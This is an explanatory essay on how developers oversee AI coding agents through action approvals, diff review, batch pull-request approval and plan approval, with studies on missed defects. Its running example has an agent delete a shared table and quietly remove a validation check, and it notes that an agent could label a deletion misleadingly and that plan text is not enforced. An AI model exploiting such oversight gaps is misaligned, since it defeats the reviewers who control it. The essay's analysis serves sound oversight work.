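People who stop approving each action may still supervise the agent in another way. In Anthropic's usage study, published in February 2026, Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from checking each action beforehand, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

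That reading is plausible, and it is a reason not to treat every automatic approval as neglect. But a higher interruption rate doesn't prove that people are watching closely. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that the product's settings start everyone with manual approval. The users with the most sessions are also unusual. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. Users who were less enthusiastic, or who had bad early experiences with the agent, would have been less likely to reach that number.

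Users also interrupt agents mostly for reasons other than danger. Anthropic had a model classify a sample of 500,000 interruptions. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

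Based on these patterns, Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, and that it matters more whether people can intervene when they need to. People can often interrupt in time when the agent is making edits or its work drifts off course. In the payment example, though, the command that deletes the shared table would probably finish before the developer had read it.

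## Accepting edits by hunk or by file

Since a developer can usually undo an edit to a project file, many code editors let the agent make its edits without stopping, then show the developer a diff with controls for keeping or discarding each hunk. The payment upgrade would require 23 such decisions, or 6 if the developer decided file by file.

### How Git forms hunks

Git let developers select changes hunk by hunk long before coding agents existed. In an example from Git's *Interactive Staging*, a developer changes one number so that a program lists 30 entries of a project's history instead of 25. Git prints the old line with a minus sign and the new line with a plus sign, along with three unchanged lines above and three below for context. The header, `@@ -22,7 +22,7 @@`, means that the hunk covers seven lines starting at line 22 in both versions of the file.

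Git then prompts the developer for a letter to decide whether to stage the hunk, which means including it in the next commit (a saved version of the project). `y` stages the hunk and `n` leaves it out. `a` stages the hunk and all later ones in the file, and `d` leaves them all out. `s` splits the hunk, and `e` opens it for editing.

Staging doesn't alter the files on disk. According to Git's manual, the chosen hunks go into a separate staging area. If a developer stages 22 of the 23 hunks in the payment example and then runs the tests, the tests still run against all 23. To test the version that will go into the commit, they first have to set the last hunk aside.

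Git normally puts two changes in one hunk if six or fewer unchanged lines separate them, because their context lines then touch or overlap. The `s` command can split the hunk if at least one unchanged line lies between the changes. If the changed lines are adjacent, the developer has to separate them by editing the hunk by hand. According to the manual, it is easy to get confused when doing this and produce a patch that Git can't apply. CodeBuddy's *Diff Review* describes an AI coding assistant that also groups changes with three lines of context.

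### Edits that are on disk before the review

In Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, a developer using GitHub's Copilot agent can choose Keep or Undo for one change, one file or everything. According to VS Code's *Review and revert agent changes*, the edits are already on disk by then, so running the program uses the new code. Keep leaves the new text in place and clears its pending-review mark. Undo restores the old text. Keep doesn't stage or commit anything in Git, but staging a change counts as keeping it.

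GitHub (2025) adopted the names Keep and Undo to describe the process more accurately, but the process still causes confusion. Visual Studio Code's own tutorial, *Reviewing and controlling agent changes*, states that edits aren't saved until the user accepts them, which contradicts the reference page.

Zed, another code editor, works similarly. Zed's *Agent Panel* describes a single view of the agent's changes across all files, where the developer can accept or reject each hunk or the whole set. If the developer instead commits the changes through Git, Zed closes the review automatically.

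Lingma, a coding assistant from Alibaba Cloud, instead shows proposed changes as a preview and applies them only after the developer accepts them, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Diff View*.

| Tool | Where the edit is during review | What accepting everything does | What happens if the developer does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git's hunk selection | On disk, but not in the next commit | Adds the edits to the next commit | They stay on disk, outside the next commit |
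| VS Code with Copilot | On disk | Ends the review and leaves the files alone | The edits stay in the files |
| Zed | On disk | Ends the review and leaves the files alone | The edits stay in the files |
| Lingma | In a preview | Applies the edits to the files | The files keep their old text |

In VS Code and Zed, an agent's edits stay in place unless somebody rejects them. This is convenient when most edits are sound, and it lets the developer try out the program before deciding. But a developer who forgets to review the edits ends up with the same files as one who approved every hunk.

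Clicking "Accept all" approves every hunk as one batch, even if the screen shows 23 separate changes. The batch can also be larger than the developer expects. Microsoft says the button in Visual Studio, its older programming environment, covers every edit since the developer last chose Keep or Undo, so one click could approve work from several requests.

Some editors can skip the review. Cursor, which became Grok Build in November 2026 (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026), shows its Keep and Undo buttons only when the Inline Diffs setting is on. In the forum thread *Cursor 3.5.17 removed Keep/Undo and applies Agent changes directly*, a user whose buttons had disappeared after an update couldn't find the setting. A reply explained that a pop-up in the editor had called the same option Auto Keep.

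### When one hunk needs another

The buttons beside each hunk suggest that the developer can decide on each one separately, but that isn't always so. Suppose the agent in the payment example renames a function and updates the code that calls it:

```
payments.py
- def charge(amount):
+ def charge_card(amount):

checkout.py
- charge(total)
+ charge_card(total)
```

If the developer keeps the first hunk and discards the second, the checkout page calls `charge`, which no longer exists. If they keep only the second, it calls `charge_card`, which doesn't exist. The program works only if they keep both or discard both. If five places called the function, there would be six hunks and 64 combinations of keeping and discarding them, only two of which would leave every call working.

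A missing function produces an error, but other dependent hunks can fail silently when a developer accepts only some of them. Suppose the old payment library expected dollars and the new one expects cents. One hunk changes the library's version number, and another multiplies each amount by 100. Each hunk looks reasonable by itself. If the developer accepts only the first, the program still runs but charges customers a hundredth of the price. If the developer accepts only the second, it charges them 100 times the price.

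The VS Code tutorial argues for deciding hunk by hunk using the example of an agent that makes ten changes to a file, nine of them correct. The developer can keep the nine and undo the one. This works well when the bad change is independent of the others, as in the payment example, where restoring the check on negative amounts shouldn't affect the other 22 hunks. But the resulting version is untested, because the agent's final test run covered only the version with all 23 hunks, one of about 8.4 million possible combinations. The developer should run the tests again after rejecting any hunk.

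When other hunks depend on the faulty one, it is often safer to send it back to the agent. OpenAI's *Review* describes how users of the Codex app can comment on a line of the diff and ask the agent to address the comment. The agent can then change the dependent hunks as well, although the developer has to read the new diff. In one of VS Code's review windows, the developer can mark a file as reviewed, but the editor clears the mark if anyone changes the file again, so even a one-line correction means the whole file needs another review.

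### Grouping by file or by purpose

A list of hunks makes it hard to see which changes depend on each other, because hunks group changed lines by position rather than by purpose. The rename is one decision spread over at least two hunks. Conversely, if the deleted check on negative amounts is two lines below a legitimate change to a library call, Git will show both in one hunk, and a plain yes or no will apply to both.

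Grouping by file helps a little. The developer reads all the changes to `payments.py` together and may notice that one of them removes a safeguard the others rely on. But the function and its callers are in different files, so a developer who accepts one file and rejects the other still breaks the program.

Grouping edits by purpose would put the rename with its callers, and the new library version with the conversion to cents. Git's guide likewise recommends dividing work into logically separate commits so that colleagues can review them easily. The reviewer can also check each hunk against the group's stated purpose. Deleting a check on negative amounts doesn't help rename a function, so it would look out of place in that group.

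But somebody has to do the grouping. If the agent does it, it may put the deleted check under a heading such as "Update validation for the new library", which makes the deletion look intentional. A reviewer who trusts the heading could be worse off than one with no heading.

In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) summarise their earlier survey of 1,355 developers. Only 10.2% considered alphabetical order the best way to go through a change that spans several files, and two thirds wanted tools that group related files and let them choose the order.

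The experimental evidence is more modest. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2018), 28 professional developers and graduate students reviewed changes to a small arcade game. The changes gave one of the game's enemies new behaviour and moved a method that several enemies shared into a common place. They came to about 100 lines in seven files, with three planted defects. Half of the reviewers received everything in one pull request, and the other half received the new behaviour and the moved method as separate pull requests.

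| | One mixed pull request | Two separate pull requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted defects found, out of 42 chances | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Median review time | 13 min 51 s | 12 min 39 s | 0.66 |

Separating the changes didn't help people find more defects, though with 14 reviewers in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm. The clearest difference was that reviewers of the mixed pull request raised more false alarms. One, for example, wrongly complained that only one class used a certain method. This fits the idea that mixing two kinds of work confuses reviewers, but the evidence is only seven comments in total, and the researchers didn't correct for testing several outcomes.

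An earlier study was more favourable. di Biase and colleagues report that Tao and Kim (2015) found that students did better on review tasks when the changes were separated, and took about the same time. I think grouping edits by purpose is worth doing, mainly because it keeps dependent edits together, but I wouldn't count on it to reveal faults.

### Which file comes first

However a tool groups the edits, the reviewer has to read them in some order, and most tools list files alphabetically. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, tested whether the order matters. They gave 106 people a change of five files, each between 44 and 63 lines long, and didn't mention that two of the files contained a defect. One defect denied a discount to customers at membership level 2, contrary to the comment above the code. The other was a missing `break` statement, which made the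 program apply the wrong shipping cost to the UK. Each person saw one faulty file first and the other last, with the order chosen at random.

| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Missing discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

When the file with the missing discount came last, reviewers' chance of finding the defect fell by about two fifths. The odds, which are the ratio of reviewers who found it to those who didn't, fell by 64%. Reviewers were also less likely to find the missing `break` when its file came last, but that difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.346). Perhaps the discount error took more patience to find, since reviewers had to compare the code with its description.

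Participants also had the first file on screen for longer than the last, an average of 8.6 minutes compared with 6.1. When asked afterwards about the missing discount, though, 73% said its position hadn't influenced whether they found it.

The pattern in real projects is weaker. Rahman and colleagues examined 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects and found that the share of changed files that were later part of a bug fix rose from 56.7% for files in first position to 61.5% for files in thirtieth. Position may not be the cause, because only very large pull requests have a thirtieth file, and alphabetical order tends to put certain kinds of file near the end.

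A separate button for each hunk therefore doesn't ensure that each hunk gets the same attention. If the deleted check is in `validation.py`, the developer will probably read that file last of the six. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that tools show the most problematic files first. That takes the reviewer no extra time, but the tool or the agent has to guess correctly which files those are, and some other file will then come last.

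### What developers inspect in agents' edits

Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers how they review code that agents write. Sixty-three percent compared it with the requirements, 56% inspected diffs and 38% relied on automated tests. Fifty-five percent found large or multi-file changes difficult to review, and 51% had trouble spotting problems in code that looked plausible. Sixty-nine percent agreed that reading line by line can't keep up with the amount of code agents produce.

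Tests are an obvious substitute when reading every line is unrealistic. Wu and colleagues cite earlier interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which developers who found an agent's code hard to follow sometimes took passing tests as evidence that it was correct. In the payment example, the tests pass even though the check on negative amounts is missing, so a developer who relied on them would accept the faulty hunk.

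### What edit review leaves out

Even a developer who reads every hunk in the editor may not see every changed file. VS Code lists edits for review only if the agent makes them with supported editing tools. If the agent upgrades the payment library by running an installer, the installer may rewrite the file that records which library versions the shop uses. That change appears in Git's diff but not among the edits with Keep and Undo buttons.

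The Codex app avoids this gap by taking its list of changes from Git. That list also includes the developer's own uncommitted work, so clicking "Revert all" to remove the agent's edits could discard that work too. Neither list would include the deleted table.

Some edits take effect as soon as the agent saves them, so a later review comes too late. For particular files, VS Code can require the developer to approve an edit before the agent saves it, much like a shell command. Its example covers certain editor settings and files named `.env`, which often hold passwords.

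Tools often have separate settings for approving edits and commands, and the names of the settings don't always make this clear. A reply in the forum thread *Cursor keeps forcing auto-accept when in agent mode* explains that Cursor's "Ask Every Time" setting applies to terminal commands, not edits. Someone who turns it on expecting to approve each edit will find the edits already in their files.

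Even among the careful code reviewers surveyed by Wu and colleagues, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who gave agents more freedom also didn't seem to compensate with closer checks. The researchers compared how much autonomy developers allowed in 11 kinds of work with how they approved seven types of action. More autonomy was associated with more frequent approval without close review in 48 of the 77 combinations, and it was not associated with greater use of safeguards in any comparison. Only 41 of the 203 developers said they logged or audited what their agents did, though they could find the deletion of the shared table in a log of the agent's commands.

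## Approving a finished batch of changes

A developer can also let the agent finish, then accept or reject the whole result at once. Long, unattended tasks more or less require this. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article published by Anthropic, quotes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro whose agent ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. without needing a decision from him and produced three pull requests for him to decide on in the morning.

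### From the agent's branch to the merge

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent is a typical case. It saves its work to a branch, a separate line of versions that leaves the main version unchanged. According to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, it can write only to branches whose names begin with `copilot/`. When it finishes, it requests a review of its pull request.

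The project's automated tests come next. On GitHub they usually run as workflows, sets of commands that start when somebody submits changes. When Copilot submits the changes, GitHub doesn't run the workflows until a person clicks "Approve and run workflows". GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* advises people to inspect the changes before clicking, because workflows can have access to passwords and other secrets. A developer who follows this advice reads some of the diff before finding out whether the code passes its tests.

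This wait slows the work down, so administrators can switch it off, as GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains. But GitHub warns that unreviewed code might then gain write access to the project or reach its secrets. Running the tests can have effects of its own before anyone decides whether to merge.

The reviewer then reads the diff and the test results, and can approve the pull request, ask Copilot for changes in a comment, or push corrections to the branch. If the project requires approvals, one from the person who requested the work doesn't count, so someone else has to approve it. This stops developers from using an agent to bypass the approval rule on their own, but the second person may know less about what the agent was supposed to do.

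The second reviewer can be an AI. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September that an AI reviewer's approval can count towards the required number of approvals. The option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. GitHub cancels the approval if anyone pushes new commits, as it would a person's.

### What the reviewer gains and gives up

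A finished batch shows how the parts fit together. In the payment example, the reviewer can see the new library version alongside the conversion from dollars to cents, and doesn't have to guess whether the agent will add the conversion later. The test results apply to the exact version that the project would merge, which isn't true if a developer keeps 22 hunks and discards one. The agent also interrupts the developer once instead of 40 times.

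Tests that pass rule out only the faults they check for. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment on how people oversee coding agents, distinguishes blatant defects, which make the visible checks fail, from silent defects, which pass them. The missing check on negative amounts is a silent defect. A reviewer can find it only by reading the code closely, thinking about what the shop requires, or trying a negative payment.

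The main drawback is that the reviewer learns of mistakes late. If the agent misunderstands the new library in its fifth call, the remaining 35 may build on that misunderstanding. A check midway would limit the wasted work but interrupt the reviewer again. The reviewer must also approve or reject the whole batch, unless they take it apart or send it back.

Rejecting a batch doesn't undo anything the agent has already done outside the branch. If the developer rejects the payment upgrade, the shop keeps its old code, but the shared database table the agent deleted is still gone.

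### How the chances add up

Suppose that each change in a batch is sound with probability *p*, and that the changes are independent, so a fault in one makes a fault in another neither more nor less likely. A batch of *n* changes is then faultless with probability *p*ⁿ. For *p* = 0.98:

| Changes in the batch | Chance that all are sound | Average number of bad changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 0.02 |
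| 10 | 82% | 0.2 |
| 23 | 63% | 0.46 |
| 50 | 36% | 1 |
| 100 | 13% | 2 |

If 2% of an agent's changes are bad, a perfect reviewer who rejected every batch with a bad change would turn down 64% of batches of 50. The average rejected batch would contain about 1.6 bad changes and 48.4 sound ones. Batching doesn't change the agent's error rate, but it makes each bad change delay dozens of sound ones.

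Real faults often aren't independent. In the extreme case, the agent might misunderstand the task 2% of the time and get all 50 changes wrong when it does. Batches would still average one bad change, but 98% of them would have none. Rejecting a whole batch makes much more sense in that case.

Reviewers short of time may read only a sample. Suppose that 2 of 100 changes are bad and the reviewer picks 20 at random. The first bad change falls outside the sample with probability 80/100. If it does, 79 of the other 99 changes are also outside, so:

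P(both missed) = (80/100) × (79/99) ≈ 0.64

The sample includes both bad changes only about 4% of the time. The reviewer would have to read 69 of the 100 changes to have at least a 90% chance of reading a bad one.

That assumes the reviewer recognises every bad change they read. If they recognise only half, the chance of catching neither rises to 81%. Even half may be too high, since reviewers in the arcade-game experiment by di Biase and colleagues found 37 planted defects out of 84 chances, or 44%.

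Sampling works much better for common faults. If 20 of the 100 changes were faulty, a random sample of 20 would miss all of them less than 1% of the time. A small sample can therefore show that an agent has made many faulty changes, but finding no faults in it is weak evidence that the whole batch is correct.

### Do reviewers miss more in larger changes?

The best evidence on missed faults comes from reviews of code that people wrote. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compared two sets of reviews from Chromium OS, a large open-source operating system. Reviewers had caught a security defect in 516 of the reviews and approved a change containing one in the other 374. The researchers found the missed defects by tracing them back from later bug reports.

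The number of directories (folders) that a change touched was the best predictor of whether the reviewer caught the defect, out of the 12 review attributes in the researchers' final model. Its odds ratio was 0.76, which the researchers interpret to mean that the odds of catching the defect fell by about a quarter for each extra directory. Reviewers caught more defects in reviews that took longer. Those who had done more reviews overall caught slightly fewer, and the researchers suggest fatigue and haste as possible reasons.

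The kind of defect mattered a great deal. Reviewers had caught 73 of the 83 race conditions (errors in the timing of simultaneous operations) in the data, but only 9 of the 81 failures to validate input. The missing check on negative payments is a failure to validate input. These fractions aren't true detection rates, because the researchers collected the caught and missed defects separately, but the difference is large.

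Fregnan and colleagues found a related pattern in 219,476 pull requests from Java projects. Later files received fewer comments than earlier ones, even after accounting for the number of changed lines and whether a file contained tests. A comment doesn't necessarily identify a defect, but the pattern fits their experiment on file order.

Dividing a change doesn't necessarily help reviewers find more defects, and it didn't in the experiment by di Biase and colleagues. Their reviewers still had to read the same amount of code, though, and Chromium's reviewers may have missed more because a widely spread change involves more code to understand. If so, an agent that submits five small pull requests instead of one large one leaves the reviewer with about as much code to understand, unless different people review them or somebody drops some of the work.

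Researchers have mostly studied how the size of agents' pull requests relates to their acceptance. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites an analysis by Destefanis and colleagues in which projects merged larger changes less often, whichever agent had written them. Reviewers may have found more faults in the larger changes or been unwilling to read them. The larger changes may also have conflicted more often with other people's work. *AgenticFlict* (2026), a study of such conflicts, recommends controlling the size of agents' changes for that reason. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less and gave more weight to the size of the change.

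### Acceptance and detection

A project's acceptance rate for pull requests, like the approval rate for permission prompts, says little about how many faulty ones reviewers stop.

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) began with 11,048 closed pull requests by agents in popular GitHub projects. The projects had merged 6,774 of them (61%). *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) summarizes the study and reports that only 35.7% of the rejections reflected a clear failure by the agent. It also cites Alam and colleagues, who found that a common reason for leaving an agent's fix unmerged was that another pull request had already solved the problem.

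Whether a pull request is approved is also related to who submits it. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) modelled the outcomes of 40,214 pull requests using 64 features. The submitter's attributes were the strongest predictors for both people's and agents' work.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents and found that 61.4% had no recorded review. It also compared agents' and people's pull requests within the same projects, which considerably changes how to interpret that figure. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts.

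| | Agents, all projects | Agents, shared projects | People, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| At least one person commented | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

Within the same projects, people were about as likely to comment on an agent's pull request as on a colleague's, so the 61.4% figure seems to depend largely on which projects the agents were working in. It also overstates how often changes go unreviewed, since a person can read a diff and merge it without commenting.

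The content of the comments did differ. On agents' pull requests, 26% of people's comments gave instructions to an AI tool, compared with 2% on pull requests written by people. About 66% counted as human review, compared with 94%, and that category included remarks as brief as "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). When people do review agents' code, they may have more to sort out. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers went back and forth for 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on code written by people.

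Takerngsaksiri and colleagues come closer to measuring missed faults because they tracked what happened after the merge. For each merged pull request, they searched the next 30 days for another that was labelled as a fix and changed at least one of the same files. Two of the researchers classified a sample of these pairs, and a language model classified the rest. When they checked the model's work, 90% of the pairs it had classified as direct fixes were correct.

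Of 4,505 merged pull requests by agents, 203 (4.5%) had a confirmed fix within 30 days. In projects that merged work from both agents and people, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' work as for the people's (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The data end in July 2025, so they describe much weaker agents than those now in use.

The true share of faulty merges must be higher than 4.5%. The method leaves out fixes that took longer than a month or changed only other files, and it can't count faults that nobody noticed. If no customer tried a negative payment in the first month, the merge in the example would count as a success despite the missing check.

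The amount of review was a poor guide to which merges would need fixing. Across all projects, merges that later needed a fix had received slightly less review. Within a single project, with the number of files held constant, review time made no clear difference, but pull requests with more review comments and other review activity were more likely to need a fix. Reviewers probably spend more effort on work that already looks troublesome. The number of commits was the clearest warning sign. A pull request with ten times as many commits as another from the same project had 6.1 times the odds of a later fix.

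### One rule applied thousands of times

Google regularly approves much larger batches than any of these. Wright's *Large-Scale Changes* describes how the company's engineers make the same kind of edit in hundreds of thousands of places, for example to rename a widely used function. Software almost always writes the edits, and most have almost no effect on how the programs behave.

The engineer first sends a short proposal to a committee of about a dozen people. Once it agrees, a tool called Rosie divides the edits into pieces, mostly along the boundaries between projects. Each piece has to be safe to submit alone, so edits that depend on one another stay together. Rosie runs every test that a piece could affect, sends the piece to a reviewer, and submits it after approval. Small pieces also make failures easier to trace. Wright says that the cause of a failed test is fairly simple to find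 in a change of 25 files, but very hard to find in one of 10,000.

For mechanical edits, the committee often assigns all the pieces to one "global approver", who knows the language or library and what the edits should look like. The approver uses software to approve the pieces that match the expected pattern and reads only the exceptions, such as edits that conflicted with someone else's work.

Google tried asking each project's owners to review their own piece of the batch, but found that they trusted the engineers behind the edits too much and often only skimmed the edits. It now involves the owners mainly when a piece needs their knowledge of the project.

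This works because the faults are strongly correlated. If the renaming rule is wrong, it will be wrong in nearly every place it applies, so a reviewer will see the problem in a handful of edits. The software checks for the exceptions that a small sample would miss. But Wright doesn't report how many faults get through, and the process has known gaps. For instance, it ignores tests that have recently been unreliable, so it can miss a fault that only such a test would reveal.

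A coding agent's batch is usually different, because the agent may decide each edit separately. The 23 hunks in the payment example don't follow from one rule, so the developer learns little about the other 20 by reading three. For repetitive work, the developer could instead have the agent write a script that makes the edits, then review the script and any cases the script couldn't handle.

### Insurance denials signed in batches

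A March 2023 ProPublica investigation of Cigna, an American health insurer, shows batch approval at its worst, if the account is right. According to Consumer Action's (2023) summary of the investigation, an algorithm compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures that Cigna considered acceptable for it, and flagged mismatches. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches.

According to the investigation figures in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. The system let them deny claims without opening the patient's file. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

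Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In an interview broadcast by OPB, the reporter Maya Miller discussed the company's statements that the system pays claims quickly and frees doctors for complex cases, and that a denial shouldn't cost patients anything extra if they use in-network providers. Miller agreed that the system automatically approves some claims, but said the investigation was about the ones it denied.

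The account rests partly on former employees who spoke anonymously and partly on an internal spreadsheet that listed how many cases each doctor had handled. Former Cigna doctors said the numbers counted denials. Cigna didn't answer detailed questions about the numbers.

The courts haven't settled the matter. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) for a proposed class action in California, patients allege that Cigna's doctors denied thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". A federal judge let part of the case proceed in March 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). The judge dismissed the claims that Cigna had improperly denied benefits to the six named plaintiffs, but allowed them to amend those claims.

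By 24 August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed that day, the two sides proposed March 2027 as the end of arguments over whether the case could proceed as a class action. The schedule at the time set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over the same process is under way in Connecticut.

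### When one answer can cover a batch

At both companies, one person's decision covered many items that software had selected. The reported denials were alike in that each diagnosis didn't match the treatment on the list. But whether a denial was right could depend on the patient's condition, which was recorded in a file the doctor didn't have to open. Items are alike in the way that matters for batch approval only if the same facts determine whether each one is right. Renaming a function meets that condition because, apart from a few exceptions that software can find, the new name is either correct everywhere or wrong everywhere.

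The items also need a test that would fail if the feared fault were present. Google tests each piece against everything it might affect. In the payment example, the developer could add a test that attempts a negative payment. With the check missing, the test would fail and block the pull request, so nobody would have to notice a deleted line among 23 hunks. The published accounts of Cigna's process describe no comparable test, and a patient had to appeal to get a wrong denial corrected.

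Finally, somebody has to be able to undo a mistake that gets through, without more loss or disruption than the people affected can accept. Half of the fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found within 30 days came in the first week, so it helps if a merge stays easy to reverse for at least a week. But reversing a merge restores only the code. If the shop has already paid out money on negative charges, it still has to recover it.

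A reviewer can reasonably approve a batch with one answer when its items are alike, tested and reversible. The payment upgrade only partly meets that standard. The reviewer could approve the renamed functions together after a quick look, but the change to the validation check needs a separate decision, and the table deletion needed a separate decision before it ran.

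## Approving a plan before the work starts

Someone who reviews a finished batch may not learn that the agent misunderstood the task until all the work is done. With plan approval, the agent describes what it intends to do and starts only once a person agrees. Correcting a misunderstanding then means changing a few sentences instead of 23 hunks. But the person has only a description to judge, with no diff or test results to check it against.

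### From a request to an approved plan

In Claude Code, the user turns on plan mode with a keyboard shortcut or by starting a request with `/plan`. The agent then reads files, runs shell commands to explore the project, and writes a plan. Anthropic says edits to source code stay blocked until the user approves the plan, except in terminal sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permission checks.

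The planning stage isn't strictly read-only, because shell commands can change things. By default, the automated reviewer decides which commands may run during planning. If it is unavailable, the user must approve any command that isn't on a built-in read-only list. In the payment example, an agent that ran the existing tests to see how the shop works could write records to the shared test database while still planning.

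When the plan is ready, the user can approve it and let the automated reviewer check later actions, approve it and review each edit, or keep planning and tell the agent what to change. The user can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it.

Cursor's *Plan Mode* describes a similar process in the company's code editor. The agent asks clarifying questions, researches the code and writes a plan. The user can edit the plan through the chat or as a file, then clicks a button to start the work. If the result isn't what the user wanted, Cursor recommends reverting the changes, making the plan more specific and running it again.

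### What approval authorizes

Approving a plan in Claude Code switches the session to the permission mode named in the option the user chose. That mode, not a fixed list of approved tool calls, determines which later actions need approval. If the user chose to review each edit, the agent still has to ask before each one. If the user chose the automated reviewer, it checks actions in place of routine prompts. When the automated reviewer isn't available, that option is replaced by one that accepts edits automatically. In sessions started with permission checks bypassed, it is replaced by one that turns off further prompts.

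Two developers could approve the same plan in different modes, and only one would see a prompt before the agent deleted the table. Rules that block an action apply in every mode, even if the approved plan includes that action.

Users can also approve a plan and its results separately. Replit's coding agent lets users approve a plan, then builds it in the background. By default, the finished changes take effect only after the user reviews and applies them.

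An approved plan may limit the agent only through its effect on the model. According to *Agent mode and Plan mode*, from the data company Snowflake, clicking "Build" in the company's coding tool attaches the plan file as context and starts the agent on the steps in order. A line in that file such as "don't touch shared databases" is only an instruction to the model. To enforce it, the developer needs a permission rule or a login that can't delete tables in those databases.

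### Why users reject 39% of plans

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, and takes the difference as a sign that users scrutinize plans more. Anthropic may well be right, since a task usually needs far fewer plans than tool calls, which gives people less chance to develop a habit of approving them. Plans also describe the intended work in plain language, and a developer can compare "replace the payment library" with what they wanted more easily than they can work out what a dense shell command does.

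But rejecting a plan is also the ordinary way to ask for a revision. The option is labelled "No, keep planning", and a developer might choose it just to change the name of a function. Someone who sends a plan back twice for small changes and then approves it has rejected two plans out of three. If every task ended with an approved plan, a 39% rejection rate would mean about two requests for changes for every three approvals. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the rejections were requests for revisions.

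A plan also gives people more to disagree with. Suppose that it contains *n* separate choices and that the user objects to each with probability 3%, the rejection rate for permission prompts. If the objections are independent and any one of them leads to a rejection, then:

P(plan rejected) = 1 − 0.97ⁿ

For 16 choices, this comes to 39%, so users could reject plans 13 times as often as prompts without examining each choice any more carefully.

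The tasks probably differ too. Cursor recommends planning when the requirements are unclear or several approaches are valid, but not for quick changes. People who follow that advice ask for plans on the tasks where they are most likely to dislike the first proposal.

The two rejection rates can't separate these explanations. As with permission prompts, that takes a test with planted faults.

### Plans that look right

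*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 248 people used an agent to complete six everyday tasks in a simulation. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than current ones, and three of its six plans were flawed. Some participants could edit the plans, some could correct the agent as it carried out each step, some could do both, and some neither.

The table covers the 63 people who could do neither. They saw each plan and said whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. The trust percentages are calculated from the paper's scores.

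| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Repay a credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set and change alarms | Sound | 94% | 95% |
| Book return flights | Sound | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

On average, people trusted the flawed plans about as often as the sound ones (86% and 87%). Trusting the credit card plan was defensible, since the agent usually got the right result despite the flaw. The currency plan is the clearest failure, because most people trusted it and it never worked.

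That plan put both exchanges in one step. The software turned each step into a single action, so it carried out one exchange and dropped the other. Comparing the plan with the request would not have revealed the fault, because the plan included both exchanges. To spot it, a person had to remember from the tutorial how the software handled steps.

Editing helped only a little. In the two groups that could edit plans, the success rate for the currency task rose from 0% to 10% and 13%. People also damaged plans that were already correct. The success rate for the alarm task was 95% and 89% in the groups that couldn't edit, but 75% and 82% in the groups that could.

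He and colleagues call such plans "convincingly wrong" and suggest that people trusted them because they were clearly structured and covered most requirements. One participant "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". Current models write better plans than GPT-3.5 did, so flawed plans should be less common. But people may not get better at noticing the flawed ones, and the research on rare targets suggests people could get worse at it.

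### Making people think about the plan

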